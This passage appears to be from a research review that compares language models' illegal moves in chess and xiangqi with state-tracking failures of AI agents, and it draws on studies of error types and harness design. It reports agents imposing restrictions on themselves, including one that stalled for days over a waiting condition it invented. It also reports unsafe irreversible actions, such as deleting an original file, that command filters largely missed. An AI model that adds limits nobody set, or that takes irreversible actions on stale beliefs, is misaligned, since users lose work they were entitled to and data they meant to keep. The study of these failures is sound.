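Seeing the current board doesn't remove the need for state tracking either, because a player who plans ahead has to track positions that don't exist yet. When the twelve models tried out a single move on a copy of the board, the move was legal 96.3% of the time. Only 47.6% of lines with three or four moves were fully legal, whereas a line of four would be fully legal about 86% of the time if each move were as reliable as a single one. Some of this gap arises because different models chose different lengths. An agent that writes ten commands before running any of them also has to track states that don't exist yet.

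### Rejected commands as symptoms and causes

Rahman and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on rejected commands in agent work, using runs from software repair, terminal tasks and biological data analysis. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run, and two language models classified 6,967 mistakes from the software and terminal runs. Faulty actions were the most common category, at 45.1% of mistakes. This category includes commands that are invalid in the current context (the definition gives an illegal move as an example), but also wrong settings, repeated actions and edits to the wrong file.

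Only 35% of these action errors were root causes, compared with 69% of reasoning errors and 74% of memory errors. The other 65% of action errors followed from an earlier mistake, so a rejected command often results from a fault that began several steps before. For example, an agent may assume that a file exists and later get an error when it tries to open it.

Action errors are so numerous, however, that they still account for about 1,100 of the roughly 3,160 root causes, more than any other single group. The split between causes and consequences is also uncertain, because the two judges agreed on it only moderately (Cohen's kappa of 0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement). Their agreement on narrow categories was just 0.30, so the data don't support a reliable estimate of the share for rejected commands alone.

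Mistakes also clustered. In software tasks, the chance of a wrong step was 3.0% after a correct step and 40.4% after a wrong one. In terminal tasks, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%. A persistent wrong belief would produce such clusters, as a wrong belief about a pawn's position does in chess. But differences in difficulty would produce them too, because harder runs would contain more wrong steps even if no mistake led to another.

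Xu and colleagues also found repeated rejections when they examined 47 failed runs by Gemini 3 Pro Preview. In 13 runs, the agent kept repeating invalid actions despite clear feedback. In 27, it failed to retrieve or use information it had already gathered, and planning was a problem in only two. A run could fall into more than one of these groups.

These repeated actions may not be errors about the current state. In one of the environments, an agent has to turn on a set of lights, but each light responds only when other lights are in the right configuration. The agent can see every light but has to discover the rules. Repeating a failed action in the same state is pointless because it will always fail again. Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded in 44% of attempts without being given the rules and in every attempt when the instructions included them. Its main difficulty there was therefore discovering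 the rules, which the usual chess tests don't require.

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a longer history helps an agent in the software project. Gemini 3 Pro Preview succeeded 71% of the time when it could see the last 50 turns, 77% with 100, 70% with 150 and 66% with 200. They conclude that very long histories hurt performance. But a task lasted at most 120 steps, so if a turn means one step, the agent saw the same history with 150 turns as with 200. The four-point difference between those two would then be noise, and the advantage of 100 turns may be partly noise too.

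### Failures without a rejection

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *OptionWorld*, studied agents as personal assistants over 60 simulated days. The agents had to notice problems in records and messages, such as an insurer that lists a paid premium as outstanding, and resolve them before a deadline. Six systems each attempted 192 such problems three times. Zhang and colleagues sorted 1,936 of the failures by their main cause:

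| Main cause | Share of failures |
|---|---|
| Missing information, or facts that the agent did not combine or retain | 30.2% |
| A poor choice of action, or no change of approach | 21.3% |
| Restrictions that the agent imposed on itself | 18.9% |
| An error in the state or in updating it | 6.4% |
| An error in carrying out the action | 2.0% |
| Not enough evidence to tell | 21.3% |

The 6.4% figure may understate the share of failures that involve hidden state, because each failure received only one label and two of the larger groups overlap with hidden state in the sense used for games. An agent that wrongly assumes it may not contact someone is mistaken about what it can do next. An agent that reads a fact and later loses it has failed to keep the state. Counting self-imposed restrictions as state errors would raise the share to about 25%, before adding any failures from lost facts.

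One agent formed a false belief after the environment rejected its request. It saved a note that it had to wait for another record, which the rejection didn't require, and it was still waiting days later. It never repeated an invalid action, so a count of repeated commands would make it look as if it had handled the rejection well.

In 49.5% of all failed cases, the agent had obtained the key facts before the deadline. So besides remembering the state, the agent has to connect the facts to an unfinished task and act on them.

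The share of state errors is also a poor guide to which system is the most reliable. DeepSeek had the highest share, 13.9% of its classified failures, but the second-highest success rate, 48.3%. Grok had a 3.8% share and the lowest success rate, 23.6%. Grok often identified a problem and then did nothing effective about it, and a system that acts less has fewer chances to act on a wrong belief.

### How far the comparison carries

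Gumaan's work allows a fairly direct comparison between games and agent tasks, because an earlier study by the same researcher measured the corrective gain on tool calls and program repair. The gain was negative in all six models tested. In both games and agent tasks, telling models not to repeat a failed attempt had no effect, and deleting the attempt led to the most repetition. This suggests that small models process a record of failure similarly in games and in tool use. It doesn't show that a model with a low illegal-move rate in Othello will be a reliable agent.

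Researchers could test that prediction by giving many models a game with a hidden board and a set of agent tasks in which files or records change. Stronger models would probably do better at both, so a simple correlation would be weak evidence. A better test would compare models of similar general ability and check whether those that make legal moves more often also do better on the agent tasks.

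Illegal moves in games are probably only partly related to hidden-state errors in agentic tasks, because agents, unlike blindfold chess players, can list a folder again, query a database or consult their notes. In the xiangqi experiment, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 asked to see the board about once every three turns when it didn't appear automatically, and almost never when it did. A model that tracks state poorly from memory might still be a dependable agent if it checks at the right moments. Notes are less dependable than fresh observations because they can preserve a mistake, as the assistant's false waiting condition shows.

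In other ways, agent tasks are harder. A FEN record describes a chess position completely, but no one can list every fact about a computer that might matter to a task. Other people and programs also change the state. In chess, the opponent's moves appear in the record, so the moves determine the position. For an agent, the state is more like

sₜ = State(a₁, u₁, …, aₜ, uₜ)

where a₁ to aₜ are its own commands and u₁ to uₜ are changes by others. If the transcript omits those changes, even perfect tracking gives the wrong state. The agent in the archive example made no error in following its transcript. Its mistake was to rely on an old observation before an action that it could not undo.

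The software that referees a game can also give false information. Because of a fault in XiangqiBench, all 57,000 reports on whether a move gave check read "No", even when the move was checkmate. The fault did not affect the legality of moves or the winners, but Chai and colleagues acknowledge that correct reports might have changed how the models played. In agent tasks, a command can likewise report success when it has not had the intended effect.

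### Design measures with some support

The evidence favours showing an agent the current state, or at least making it easy to check. In the xiangqi experiment with corrected instructions, both models had fewer moves rejected when they could see the board than when they could see neither the board nor the commands. They did not consistently win more games, however, so showing the state addresses only part of the problem. Harness designers should also remove descriptions that conflict with the current state, since an incorrect description of the opening position seems to have caused more than two thousand illegal moves.

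When a small model's command is rejected, the safest course is to leave that command out of the error message and block exact repeats until something relevant changes. Telling the model not to repeat the command is not an adequate substitute for blocking it. The strongest models in XiangqiBench usually found a legal alternative without help, so they may gain little from a block. They could still benefit from checking the state again, because the legal alternative may rest on the same wrong belief as the rejected move.

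Checking the results of accepted commands matters at least as much. In Rahman and colleagues' software tasks, agents overlooked their first mistake in 76% of cases but still solved the task 72% of the time. In terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks. Rahman and colleagues attribute the difference to feedback, because software tests can expose an error the agent missed and confirm that a repair worked. This explanation is plausible, but the tasks differed in other ways and no experiment varied the feedback alone.

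Using another language model to look for the error is less reliable. The best of six large models found the exact first mistake in only 26.8% of failed software runs and 32.3% of failed terminal runs. Rahman and colleagues trained a small model, Scout, for this job. When Scout chose among five attempts at each terminal task, the success rate rose from 81.8% to 90.2%. But it chose after the attempts had finished, so it could not have saved a deleted file unless each attempt had run on a separate copy.

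Zhang and colleagues gave agents working on long tasks a saved note that wrongly banned contact with someone, then corrected it. The agents resumed the inquiries that the rules allowed and continued to respect genuine bans. This supports keeping the text of a rule or rejection separate from the agent's interpretation of it, so that a later check can compare the two. Reminders to act were less effective because agents sometimes restarted a task and then missed the deadline at a later step.

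Irreversible actions need a stricter check, because there may be no later error message to learn from. In Rahman and colleagues' audit, a search for suspicious command patterns missed 77% of the unsafe actions, so a list of forbidden commands would offer weak protection. In the archive example, the harness could refuse to delete the original until it had confirmed that the second copy still exists. This would catch an otherwise silent state error before the data was lost.
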